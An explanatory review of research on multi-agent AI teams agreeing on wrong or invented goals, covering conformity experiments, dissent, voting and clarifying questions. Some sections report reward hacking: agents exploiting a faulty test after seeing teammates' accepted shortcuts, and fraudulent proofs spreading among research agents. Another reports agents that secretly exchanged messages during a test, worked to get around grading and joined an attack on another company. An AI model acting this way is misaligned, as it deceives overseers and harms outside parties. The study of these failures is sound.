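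The study's figures imply that teams that started with a wrong majority ended up right in 34% of cases overall, 61% on medical questions and 11% on ethics questions. Teams also lost 17% of initially correct majorities on the ethics questions. The medical agents could search textbooks, while there is little to look up for an ethical judgment, so the ethics result may be the better guide to disagreements about a goal. The researchers say their sample doesn't fully capture software teams or agents that work mainly through shared files.

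With only two agents, as in *PARLEY*, a reader of the transcript can see whether the second confirmed the first's mistake. This happened with the pair that declared their grids identical and blamed the checking tool. But verification failures also include a single agent losing track of the puzzle, and many did no lasting harm. They occurred in 89% of successful conversations and 70% of unsuccessful ones. The goals were also exact, such as reproducing a given pattern, and all the agents ran on GPT-4o, now an old model.

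### A plan that made a team worse

The study of software agents is the closest of these to office work. Zeng and colleagues gave agents requirements for 50 real programs and compared three set-ups built on the same tools. The table shows results averaged over two Gemini 2.5 models.

| Set-up | Requirements met |
|---|---|
| One agent does everything | 45.7% |
| A developer, then a tester | 49.5% |
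| A designer, then a developer, then a tester | 27.7% |

Adding a designer nearly halved the result. The designer read the requirements and wrote a plan, and the developer received both. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the developer treated the plan as authoritative and reproduced its mistakes, although it could have checked the plan against the requirements.

If Zeng and colleagues' explanation is right, an agent's interpretation displaced the user's words even when both were in the context. But they didn't test it, for instance by giving some developers a corrected plan. The plan may have hurt simply by giving the developer a more elaborate structure to fill. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the team with a designer wrote about as much code as the team without one but spread it over twice as many files.

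The agents also tested their own work too leniently. Their programs passed 93% of the tests the agents had written, but 60% of those that a separate agent had adapted from the original projects. An agent that misreads a requirement is likely to write a test that contains the same mistake. Tests can also miss ordinary programming errors, so the gap doesn't measure misreading alone.

Agents misread 22.2% of the unmet requirements, but even these are not cases like reading A. The requirements were detailed, and people had checked them, so someone could point to the sentence an agent got wrong.

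### When a teammate's shortcut has passed

Agents can also learn from each other's work what a task seems to require. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this with programming problems that each had one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade workarounds and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete. In the team version, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, where any code that had passed the tests was labelled as accepted.

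Among agents working alone, 7% broke the rule. In teams, 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted shortcut broke the rule, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The two groups may have differed in other ways, because a problem that leads one agent to break the rule probably leads the next to do the same. Vaid therefore also planted records with and without a shortcut. A single accepted shortcut raised the rate of rule-breaking from 44% to 96% in one OpenAI model, from 9% to 86% in another and from 17% to 58% in a third. Claude Opus 5.5 never followed the example and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

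These agents may have changed their view of what the task required, or they may have imitated code that worked. Several results point to a changed view:

- When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents using the shortcut fell from 96% to 68%, although the code they saw was the same.
- Agents often cited the acceptance in their reasoning.
- An example wasn't even necessary. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 broke the rule after reading one sentence explaining that code which passes the visible tests is accepted. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record did so.

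Vaid also looked inside a small open model for signs that it represented the shortcut as permitted. On a scale where 0 was working alone and 1 was being told that cheating was allowed, the model scored 0.49 when it saw a shortcut labelled as accepted and 0.35 when it saw the same shortcut without the label. The margins of error overlap, so this is weak support.

Other results point to imitation. The 68% that still used the shortcut after the audit had been told that it was no longer acceptable. In a further experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every shortcut, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw a shortcut went on to break the rule. The record also gave the agents an example of code that passed, which they couldn't get by honest work.

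A changed view should carry over to new work, and to some extent it did. On a second problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted shortcut broke the rule, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. But when a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the difference disappeared after the hand-off. This is consistent with imitation, since the fresh agent no longer had the example, but the first agent may also have changed its view without writing it down.

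Both explanations are probably partly right. The effect of the labels is hard to explain by imitation alone. But it concerns what agents expected the system to accept, which can differ from what they thought a person wanted. Vaid scored the code they submitted, not how they described the task. The instructions stated the rule clearly, so the agents didn't have to guess at a missing instruction. If a record showed merged duplicates as "accepted", the customer-list team would have even less reason not to merge, because the manager didn't forbid it.

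Accepted shortcuts have also spread without an experimenter planting them. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a team of research agents working on mathematical proofs. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, and agents that browsed it for good techniques found fraudulent proofs.

### A shared mistake about grading

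In a security incident in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have worked separately found a way to exchange messages during a test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents shared the mistaken belief that the grader would check how they had reached their answers. They had taken this belief from a published paper, and much of their joint work went into getting around the supposed check.

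Agents could reach this belief by reading the same paper, and they also passed it on to newcomers in messages. An invented goal would likewise spread through similar interpretation and confirmation by peers. But this belief was about grading, not what the people running the test wanted. Agents that joined the resulting attack on another company recognised that it was outside their task, so they weren't acting on an honest misreading of the task.

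Some of these agents justified continuing by saying that their peers were doing the same. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, cautions that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that found it may have needed little persuading. Anderson leaves open how readily an agent will abandon its own task for one assigned by a group.

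### How much direct evidence there is

Direct evidence of shared confabulation would need a task that can be read in several ways, agents that communicate, and a record of how each agent reads the task before and after communicating. None of the studies and cases described so far has all three. Richter and Papadakis compared readings of vague tasks, but their models never exchanged messages. The debate study recorded agents' answers over several rounds of messages, but the questions had correct answers. The Village had open goals and constant communication, but no record of what each agent took the goal to be at the start.

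The software team with a designer is probably the strongest indirect evidence, because the work was realistic and a single change in the setup made the result much worse. The Global Data Mosaic resembles an invented goal more closely, but it is a single episode with nothing to compare it to. Neither case shows how often teams settle on a goal that nobody gave them.

Collections of failures may also miss many such cases. Cemri and colleagues count a run as a failure if the team doesn't achieve the intended objectives, so someone has to know what those were. Benchmarks define success in advance, which tends to remove the vagueness that lets agents invent a goal.

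## Which kinds of dissent help

A common remedy for a group that agrees too easily is to have someone disagree. On the customer-list team, an agent could bring up reading B (removing lapsed customers) after the others have settled on reading A (removing duplicates). How much this helps depends on where the objection comes from and how the team responds.

### Assigned and sincere dissent in human groups

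A devil's advocate is a group member assigned to argue against whatever the group prefers. Having one seems better than having no opposition. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 summary of the research found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, describe past research in which devil's advocacy outperformed expert-based approaches without conflict.

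Sincere dissenters seem to do better still. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a minority that really held the opposing view with three kinds of devil's advocate. People knew that the first kind agreed with the assigned position and that the second disagreed with it, but they didn't know what the third believed. The sincere minority beat all three on the quantity and quality of solutions. Even the advocate who was known to agree with the position was less effective, so playing the role seems to weaken the argument. In an earlier study, a devil's advocate mainly prompted people to think of more support for their original view. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

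Assigning someone to dissent may work best when group members already disagree. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009), three-person groups repeatedly divided money between two alternatives. Groups were less inclined to persist with a losing choice when members had started with different preferences and one also played devil's advocate. Real disagreement can also help groups consider facts that only some members have. In *The dissemination of critical unshared information*, groups considered such facts more when a minority dissented. They did so even more, and made better decisions, when every member preferred a different option.

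A language model can provide dissent in a human group. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) had 138 groups of three people choose among three job candidates, with some of the facts split between members. In two-thirds of the groups, a model summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and proposed another candidate when the group seemed to agree too soon. The model did not know who the best candidate was. Groups with the model chose correctly 56.5% of the time, compared with 32.6% for groups without it.

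The experiment doesn't show how much the devil's advocacy contributed, because no group received it without the other two kinds of help. Some of the gain may have come from better coordination, since a group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, and groups with the model were more often unanimous.

### Peer pressure on 23 models

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, tested how agents respond to dissent among their peers. They used 23 open-weight models with 14 to 70 billion parameters and graded more than a million answers. Each model first answered every question alone, then saw it again with answers from scripted peers. The questions came from MMLU (exam questions on many subjects), GPQA (very hard science questions) and SimpleQA (short factual questions without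 answer options).

The table shows how often models gave up a right answer for the peers' wrong one.

| What the peers state | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wrong answer | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Three wrong answers, one right | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four wrong answers | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| Four wrong answers, stated with certainty | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| Four wrong answers, with a short reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

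Peers that called themselves "absolutely certain" were less persuasive than peers that simply gave the answer. Adding a reason made peers slightly more persuasive on average, though the effect appeared in only 12 to 16 of the 23 models, depending on the question set. The reason was an empty one, that the answer "aligns with the standard interpretation", and an agent could write the same about reading A.

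Across the 57 MMLU subjects, conformity fell steeply as accuracy rose (a correlation of −0.92), but it had no clear relation to the number of parameters a model uses at a time. Some of the right answers were lucky guesses, but even when a model had kept its right answer against one wrong peer, four wrong peers overturned it 15% of the time on MMLU and 34% of the time on GPQA.

### A right answer or just a different one

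Replacing one of the four wrong peers with a correct one cut conformity on MMLU from 22.8% to 15.3%. Hussain and Nielbo also tried a devil's advocate, which gave a different wrong answer from the other three peers. This hardly changed how often models kept their correct answers, and on MMLU 14 of the 23 models did worse with it. Three peers backed the same wrong answer in both cases, so the correct dissenter probably helped because its answer was right, not merely because it shrank the majority.

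Asch's participants benefited even from a dissenter who was wrong. Hussain and Nielbo cite a 1969 study by Vernon Allen and John Levine whose results are closer to the models' behavior. In that study, a partner who gave the participant's own answer reduced conformity on every type of question, while a more extreme dissenter reduced it only on some.

Soffer and colleagues, by contrast, found that one right peer among seven did not reduce conformity on average. Model size explains part of the difference. The models that conformed more with an ally all had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and Hussain and Nielbo tested no models smaller than 14 billion. The size of the majority probably matters too, because a lone dissenter faces six opponents in a group of seven but only three in a group of four. When two of the seven peers were right, conformity in Soffer and colleagues' large models fell from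 7.1% to 4.3%, about as steep a drop as Hussain and Nielbo found on MMLU, but medium-sized models still didn't benefit.

Hussain and Nielbo's models also conformed much more to begin with, which left more room for improvement. The dissenter's message is unlikely to explain the difference, because in both experiments the dissenter gave the right answer without an argument. These explanations remain tentative because only one model, Gemma 3 27B, was used in both.

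How a team labels a dissenter can make its objection counterproductive. In another test by Soffer and colleagues, conformity to a wrong majority described as safety-certified was 23.5%. It rose to 35.8% when a correct peer without the certification disagreed. An agent labelled "devil's advocate" might also lose influence, but the test didn't include that label.

### Six remedies and one trade-off

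Making agents firmer has a drawback, which Hussain and Nielbo measured with two rates. Resistance is how often a model keeps a right answer when all its peers give the same wrong one. Receptivity is how often it replaces a wrong answer when all its peers give the right one. The table shows how six remedies changed resistance and receptivity, in that order, in percentage points.

| Remedy | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
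|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate: one peer gives a different answer | +1.5 / −3.7 | −0.7 / −3.7 | +0.1 / −1.0 |
| Question distillation: focus on the question and the facts | +5.1 / −5.8 | +3.9 / −5.4 | +1.8 / −0.5 |
| Empowered persona: "You are a confident, independent expert" | +4.5 / −9.5 | +8.0 / −10.8 | +5.4 / −6.4 |
| Reflection: reconsider the question on its merits | +7.9 / −15.3 | +8.3 / −16.0 | +10.0 / −8.0 |
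| Anchored reconsideration: change only for a specific reason | +4.9 / −10.7 | +4.6 / −11.2 | +5.1 / −5.6 |
| Reasoning: work through the question before answering | +2.6 / +2.2 | +4.7 / −10.0 | +5.9 / −7.3 |

On a graph of resistance against receptivity, the first five remedies and the case with no remedy lie close to a downward-sloping line (R² between 0.80 and 0.90, where 1 is a perfect fit). On MMLU, each point gained in resistance comes with a loss of about two points in receptivity. Hussain and Nielbo designed anchored reconsideration to improve both, but it showed the same tradeoff.

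The trade-off arises because these models have only their own answer and their peers' answers to judge by. A wrong majority looks the same as a right one, so an instruction that makes a model favour its own answer does so in both cases. An experiment in which the peers are always wrong would miss the harm this does when the majority is right, because a model that judges each claim on its merits would do no better in it than one that always ignores its peers.

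A short calculation shows why stubbornness alone is no gain. Consider the disagreements in which either the agent or its unanimous peers are right, and let *w* be the share in which the agent is right. It ends up with the right answer in this share of them:

*w* × resistance + (1 − *w*) × receptivity

Without a remedy, resistance on MMLU was 74.9% and receptivity was 59.6%. If the agent starts out right in half of cases (*w* = 0.5), it ends up right 67% of the time. Reflection raised resistance to 82.8% but lowered receptivity to 44.3%, which reduces that figure to 64%. An agent that never changed its answer would be right 50% of the time.

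Reflection helps only if *w* is above about 0.66, meaning the agent is right in more than about two-thirds of its disagreements with four unanimous peers. This might happen if the peers share a habit or have copied one another, but the agent can't tell from their answers whether either is true.

Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) found a similar trade-off in four small models in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*. After an instruction to reconsider, unanimous wrong peers misled the models in 41.2% of cases, down from 63.9% without it. Unanimous right peers also corrected them less often, in 33.4% of cases, down from 52.7%.

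In their experiment, wrong peers also had more influence than right ones. Compared with a group that gave mixed answers, unanimous wrong peers raised harmful changes by 47 percentage points, while unanimous right peers raised helpful changes by 19. Some of this gap may arise because the questions a model first gets wrong are usually harder.

### When reasoning helps

Reasoning was the only remedy that raised both resistance and receptivity on MMLU, although neither increase was statistically reliable across all 57 subjects. Hussain and Nielbo then separated the 20 subjects in which a model can typically work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, from the 37 that depend on recall. Resistance rose from 70.7% to 77.9% and receptivity from 62.9% to 72.5% in the reasoning subjects, while neither changed reliably in the recall subjects. They chose this division after noticing the pattern,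 but a rater who knew nothing about the study classified 56 of the 57 subjects the same way.

Reasoning can supply evidence that doesn't come from the peers. It didn't help in this way on SimpleQA, where there is nothing to work out, or on GPQA, where the models could rarely complete the derivation. Hussain and Nielbo expect that looking something up would help more widely, but didn't test this.

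In Qu and colleagues' experiment, reasoning made models harder to mislead but harder to correct. The models could see their first answer and the reasoning behind it, which may have led them to keep their wrong answers. Hussain and Nielbo's models did not see their earlier answers.

This exception probably doesn't extend to the customer list, because an agent can't work out from "clean up" which reading the manager meant. If the whole team were told to stand firm, the agent that found the complaint about customers who never buy anything would find it easier to hold on to reading B, but the other four would probably be slower to accept that reading.

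### Whether an agent can play the opponent

A team that assigns a dissenter also needs that agent to keep to its role. *When Roles Fail* (Dietrich, 2026) tested this with a system in which models assess political statements from a critical, balanced or charitable standpoint. A separate model judged which standpoint each text actually took.

Gemini 2.5 Flash kept to the critical role in 80% of its texts but sometimes endorsed statements that the evidence supported, as in two of five texts about the claim that rent control makes housing less affordable for new tenants. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept to the charitable role in only 10% of its texts. It was then given a revised prompt to look for a valid core or understandable intention even in statements that a fact-check contradicted. With this prompt, it took the charitable view in all 44 texts where it rated the statement's factual basis as good,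 in 18 of 35 where it rated it as neutral, and in none of the 71 where it rated it as distorted.

Some of these failures may have been obedience to the original prompt, which gave fact-check results priority over the role. Mistral Large kept to the charitable role 67% of the time and Claude 39%, but Mistral Large was also the judge, so it assessed its own texts.

No fact-check would contradict reading B, so the neutral group is the closest comparison. Claude kept to its role in that group about half the time. An agent with a strong habit of reading "clean up" as removing duplicates may therefore be an unreliable advocate for B. Only naming a second possible reading would be an easier task for it.

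### Choosing which agents read each other

Another approach tries to protect dissent by controlling whose answers each agent reads. In *Group Perspective Matters*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a program to choose, after each round of debate, which teammates' answers each agent sees next. A second program adjusts how random each agent's wording is. They report that their method got better results than other debate methods and used fewer resources on four mathematical and four question-answering tasks.

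The method compares every pair of agents and scores the similarity of their conclusions and reasoning from 0 to 1. It then calculates an agent's uncertainty as

*V*/(*V* + *E*)

where *V* is the number of agents and *E* the sum of the agent's similarity scores with its teammates. Suppose four agents favour A and one favours B, with a similarity of 0.9 between the A agents and 0.4 between each of them and the B agent. An A agent has an *E* of 3.1 and an uncertainty of 0.62. The B agent has an *E* of 1.6 and an uncertainty of 0.76. The dissenter counts as the least certain member of the team even if it is the only one that has read the complaint.

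The program can still learn to let such an agent be heard, because it is rewarded when the team's final answer is correct. Training it this way on vague tasks would require past instructions with a record of what each person meant. A program trained only on mathematics would have no basis for deciding whether to give the agent favouring B more influence.

### What dissent can do for a goal

None of these experiments used a vague task, where dissent can help in a different way, by showing that the instruction is ambiguous. An agent that says "clean up" could mean removing lapsed customers is right about the instruction, whichever reading the manager had in mind. But this doesn't show that she meant removing them. A devil's advocate can also point out the ambiguity, even though it hardly helped models keep their right answers to factual questions.

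Dissent is better evidence of what the manager meant when it is sincere than when it is assigned. In the earlier example, 60% of managers mean A, and agents choose A with probability 0.95 if the manager means A and 0.90 if she means B. If four agents choose A and a fifth sincerely chooses B, the probability that the manager means A is 0.48. If the fifth chooses B only because that is its role, its choice carries no information, and the probability based on the other four is 0.65.

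However, sincere dissent is often missing when the team needs it. In 59% of jobs where the manager means B, all five agents choose A. An assigned dissenter that keeps to its role raises B every time. The table compares what can happen next, assuming that agents have no other evidence and the manager answers every question.

| What the team does | Jobs in which it asks | Jobs with the right reading |
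|---|---|---|
| Five agents choose independently and vote | 0% | 60% |
| An assigned dissenter wins the vote for B in three of every ten jobs | 0% | 54% |
| The team asks if any of the five agents sincerely chooses B | 30% | 76% |
| An assigned dissenter raises B and the team always asks | 100% | 100% |

In the second row, dissent makes the team less accurate because it replaces the more common reading with the less common one, without any evidence about this manager. In the last row, the same objection leads the team to ask the manager, so it always gets the right reading. But asking every time takes up the manager's attention, and an assigned dissenter may object to instructions that are already clear.

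Sometimes the team can check its files instead. Suppose the files contain a decisive clue in 30% of jobs, whichever reading the manager means, and the agents look for it only after someone objects. If they otherwise stick with reading A, they will be right in 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72% of jobs without asking her. For factual questions, Qu and colleagues similarly recommend responding to disagreement by verifying the answer rather than following the majority.

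The agent that found the complaint is a sincere dissenter and has a document it can show the others. It first has to speak up, which agents in the study by Mansuri and colleagues did not always do when they disagreed with the majority. If the team then votes, the agent may lose four to one, even though only it has evidence. If the others open the folder instead, they can read the complaint and judge whether it bears on this week's job.

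## Team structures and questions that bring in the intended goal

Opening the folder or asking the manager works because it brings in evidence of what she meant. Other remedies add no evidence but change which agents read each other's output, or when, so that reading B isn't dropped before someone considers it. A team needs both kinds, because without evidence it can only guess between the two readings, and if it has thought only of reading A, it may not realize there is anything to ask.

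### Writing before talking

An agent can't defer to teammates whose messages it hasn't read. A team can therefore have each agent write down its own interpretation of the goal before sharing it, as people do in a meeting procedure called the nominal group technique. On the customer-list team, each agent would receive the manager's sentence and the files, write one line on what "clean up" means, and only then open the shared plan. If one of the five agents writes "lapsed customers", the team has a record of the disagreement before any agent can defer to the others.

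In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested blind first drafts with agents that wrote research proposals, a task with no right answer. Blind drafting made contributions more varied at the start of a session, but it did not make the finished proposals more varied. On each of 20 topics, 50 separate teams of three wrote one proposal each, and the researchers estimated how many clearly different ideas the 50 proposals contained. When the agents played senior researchers, the estimates averaged 2.67 ideas per topic with blind drafts and 3.13 with open discussion from the start. When they played first-year PhD students, the average was about 2.2 either way. The paper's conclusion that blind writing consistently yields more diversity is therefore too strong.

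One possible explanation is that agents running on the same model write similar drafts when nothing disturbs them. Separate teams therefore start near the model's usual idea, whereas open discussions can go in different directions. Variety at the start matters more for a vague task, because a single line in favour of B is enough to show that the instruction is ambiguous. But if all five agents start from A, the team gets five notes in favour of A. A reader who knows the agents wrote them separately may trust this agreement even more than agreement after a discussion.

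A team can also search harder for a different answer. The method in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* draws ten answers from a model and starts a debate from the five that differ most. On factual questions, this raised the chance that at least one starting answer was right from 79% to 91% with Qwen2.5-7B and from 74% to 90% with Llama 3.1 8B. Drawing ten answers instead of five probably explains most of the rise. The effect on final accuracy, averaged over six sets of questions, was much smaller.

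| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the first answers | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Debate from varied first answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| The same, with trained confidence | 76.0% | 70.8% |

The agents in the last row were trained to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 and to take their teammates' confidence into account. The training rewarded confidence in right answers, so it would be hard to repeat for goals. An agent that always reads "clean up" as removing duplicates will probably state high confidence in that reading whatever the manager meant.

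Extra draws could still help the customer-list team. In the earlier example, a team of five that asked the manager whenever an agent chose B got 76% of jobs right. With ten draws, B turns up in half of all jobs, and a team following the same rule gets 86% right. More draws don't help if the model never produces B.

### Limited contact, mixed models and votes

Once agents start talking, a team can limit how many of each other's messages they read. In another version of the experiment by Chen and colleagues, agents split at random into small groups in every round and read only their own group's messages. They kept criticising one another more than agents in an open discussion did, and the variety of their ideas recovered midway through the session.

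A leader had the opposite effect. In teams with a leader, the other agents' messages had an average similarity of 0.63 to the leader's opening message. In leaderless teams of "PhD students", the similarity to the first speaker's message was 0.44. Other agents opened with phrases such as "building on" in about 61% of sessions with a leader, and with an objection in fewer than 1%. These results suggest that a lead agent should wait to share its interpretation until the others have written theirs.

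Going from three agents to seven raised the number of different ideas per topic only from 3.09 to 3.32. The paper emphasises that the number per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47, but each team wrote one proposal whatever its size, so that ratio would fall almost automatically. Most of these teams ran on DeepSeek-V3, now an old model, and the study measured variety of ideas rather than of readings. Separating the agents also can't protect reading B if none of them has thought of it.

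A team of different models is more likely to start with more than one reading of the goal, although models from different companies share many errors. Giving copies of one model different instructions seems to be a poor substitute. In *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, copies given different strategies, such as working backwards or trying small cases first, still made too many of the same errors for the method to be worthwhile.

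When agents disagree, a vote has an advantage over discussion until consensus because it records how many agents disagreed. *Hidden Clones* proposes voting within each model family first, and then between families. Suppose eight agents on one model choose A, and two agents from two other families choose B. A wins an ordinary vote eight to two, but B wins the vote between families two to one. This method has no advantage if the families are equally large, and it assumes that each family is right more often than wrong. Nobody can check that assumption for the manager's instruction, so the team should treat the split as a reason to ask her, not as a victory for B.

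The team can also require more than a simple majority. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) uses the votes of 28 models on four tasks to show that the best threshold can depend on which mistake is worse. Wrongly deleting a customer is usually worse than wrongly keeping one, so the customer-list team might require all five votes before it deletes anything. But the study also shows that even large committees are fallible when their members share errors, and five agents with the same habit will easily agree unanimously.

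None of these structures helps when every agent starts from A, and adding reviewers doesn't help either. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, point out that more reviewing agents can't remove the risk if they all work from the same incomplete documents. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* similarly concludes that reliability on legal questions has to come from better models or outside sources rather than from consensus.

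### What answers add

The person who set the task is the most direct source of evidence about the intended goal. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much that person's answers can help, using 100 software projects based on real freelance jobs on Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. A single agent received an incomplete request and could question a simulated client who knew the full requirements. It then had to build the software without further help, and a project counted as a success only if the software passed every test.

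| What the agent had | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The incomplete request and project files | 6% | 5% |
| The same, plus answers to its questions | 49% | 39% |
| The complete requirements | 75% | 71% |

The questions recovered between half and two-thirds of the loss caused by the missing information. GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass rate of the nine models that could ask questions, at 67%. However, the first row probably overstates the harm done by wrong goals, because the tests also depended on details an agent could hardly guess, such as how to start the program and what form its output should take. The agents also had explicit instructions to ask about such details, and a supervising model checked the client's replies for accuracy, which no one does for a busy manager.

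Agents sometimes misunderstood what the client had told them. In a separate run, they had to explain the requirements, and a judging model compared their explanations with reference answers. Depending on the model, agents wrongly explained 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully disclosed. The software met 34% to 68% of the requirements that agents explained wrongly, compared with 86% to 91% of those they explained correctly. The customer-list team could therefore ask the manager to check a short restatement of her answer before it starts deleting.

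One round of questions may not be enough. Li and colleagues also looked at the original conversations between clients and freelancers. On average, 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation, measured by time, and the rest came up later.

### Questions that separate the readings

A question can reveal a lot about a person without helping an agent decide what to do. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of choosing between two flights on the same airline with different arrival times. Asking which airline the traveller prefers would not help, but asking about an arrival deadline might settle the choice. Similarly, the customer-list team could ask the manager how to spell a street name in merged records, and she might answer without learning that the team had chosen to remove duplicates.

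CLEAT trains an agent to tell such questions apart. The training system runs the agent from the same point in a task, with the same hidden user goal, several times with a question and several times without it. The question's value is the difference in average results. A small extra program learns to predict this value, and the agent learns to use the answers better. The system repeats the comparisons during training because a question loses value if the agent learns to do the task without it.

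With Qwen3-4B, a small model, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten test settings. On a travel-planning test it scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the best alternative and 26.7% for the untrained model. In some other settings its lead was less than one point. Training guided towards questions that revealed the most about the user, rather than questions that improved the result, led to lower scores than unguided training in two of six settings.

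All the users were simulated, and the agent could ask only questions from a list supplied by another component. On a test with missing information, the agent covered every missing point in only 35% of tasks, although it answered 48% correctly.

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, also tested trained questioning on people. They removed details from descriptions of photographs and trained Qwen3-8B to recover them by questioning a simulated user. When the model could ask one question per missing detail, training raised the share of details it recovered from 27.7% to 78.2%. Without questions, trained and untrained versions recovered 14% to 18%, so the improvement came from asking rather than from better guesses. When the trained versions could choose when to stop asking, they recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less,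 mostly because they stopped too early.

In the study with people, 76 participants tried to get an image generator to reproduce a picture they could see. The trained version helped them match it more closely, in less time and with fewer questions. This is the best evidence that such training can help outside a simulation. But the participants had the intended result in front of them, whereas the manager may not have decided what to do about married couples at one address.

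Krentsel and colleagues note that people can often judge a specific result more easily than they can state the rule behind it. The team could therefore show the manager two customers' cases and ask what should happen in each.

| Listed once, last bought three years ago | Listed twice, bought yesterday | What she wants |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | Merge the entries | Remove duplicates (A) |
| Remove | Keep both entries | Remove lapsed customers (B) |
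| Remove | Merge the entries | Both |
| Keep | Keep both entries | Something else |

The two cases can also show that she wants both, which the question "A or B?" would hide. Once she answers, the team can use the same customers as test cases for its finished work.

### An audit that restored agreement

Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, found separating cases automatically. Their system had Claude Sonnet 4.6 translate each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine into formal logic five times. A solver, a program that searches for situations in which logical statements hold, then looked for a situation in which two translations of the same requirement disagreed. It found one for 12 of the 64.

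One requirement, for example, set a limit for air in the blood at flows of "0 to 200 mL/min", and another set a higher limit for "200 to 400 mL/min". The translations disagreed about a flow of exactly 200 mL/min. The system returned such cases to the model, which rewrote the requirement until all five translations agreed. Afterwards, none of the 64 requirements showed a disagreement.

This restored agreement, but not necessarily the intended reading. The model chose the new wording, and Hall and Eiers acknowledge that they didn't directly measure whether the translations matched what the original authors meant. At exactly 200 mL/min, the rewritten text applies the lower limit. That may be the safer choice, but nothing in the two sentences supports it. Another requirement was for a pump to deliver a drug "at the set rate or set volume". The new version requires "exactly the set rate" and omits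 the option of a set volume. The system shows the final text to a user, who can correct it, but the study doesn't report what any user thought of the changes.

Some of the other 52 requirements may still be vague, because one model produced all five translations and may interpret a vague requirement the same way every time.

The disagreements are still useful if the system stops before the rewriting. An engineer can easily answer whether the limit at exactly 200 mL/min should be 0.2 or 0.3 mL. Specific cases also helped the model answer questions about what the machine must do. It ended up with 55% right without feedback on its mistakes, 80% when the system named the requirement it had violated, and 98.5% when the system also gave a specific situation in which its answer failed.

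### Keeping the manager's own words

The manager's answer helps only the agents that receive it, so each agent's context should contain her original sentence, the team's question and her exact reply. A record of who said what, as in the systems that track claims, lets later agents see that the goal came from her.

An agent may still follow a teammate's plan instead of the original words, as the developer seems to have done in the software team with a designer. An agent that joins the customer-list team late could therefore write down how it interprets the manager's words before it reads the plan.

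### Whether to ask

Questions take up the manager's time, so a team needs a way to decide when one is worth asking. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a standard method from decision theory. An agent compares the result it expects if it acts now with the result it expects after hearing the answer, then subtracts the cost of asking:

net value = expected result after the answer − expected result now − cost of the question

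The agent asks a question when the net value of asking is positive. Suppose acting on a wrong reading of the customer list would waste 20 hours of work, asking the manager takes half an hour, and the answer would settle the matter. If the team assigns probability *P* to reading A, acting on it now has an expected loss of (1 − *P*) × 20 hours. The team should ask when this loss is more than half an hour, which means whenever *P* is below 0.975.

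In the earlier example, unanimous agreement among five agents with a strong shared habit justified a confidence of only 0.66. The expected loss is 0.34 × 20 = 6.8 hours, so the team should ask. If the team wrongly treats the five agents as independent judges that respond to what the manager wants, it arrives at a confidence of 0.995, expects to lose only 0.1 hours, and doesn't ask. The real expected loss is still 6.8 hours, and asking would have saved 6.3 hours on average.

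The table shows how the mistake grows with the number of agents that agree on A.

| Agents that agree | Confidence if independent | Expected loss | Confidence with the shared habit | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 4.0 hours | 61% | 7.8 hours |
| 3 | 96.6% | 0.7 hours | 64% | 7.2 hours |
| 4 | 98.7% | 0.3 hours | 65% | 7.0 hours |
| 5 | 99.5% | 0.1 hours | 66% | 6.8 hours |

A team that makes this mistake stops asking about the intended goal once four agents agree. Given the agents' shared habit, 61 would have to agree before it made sense not to ask. False agreement thus makes the team less likely to ask the question that would expose it, and adding reviewers lowers the chance further.

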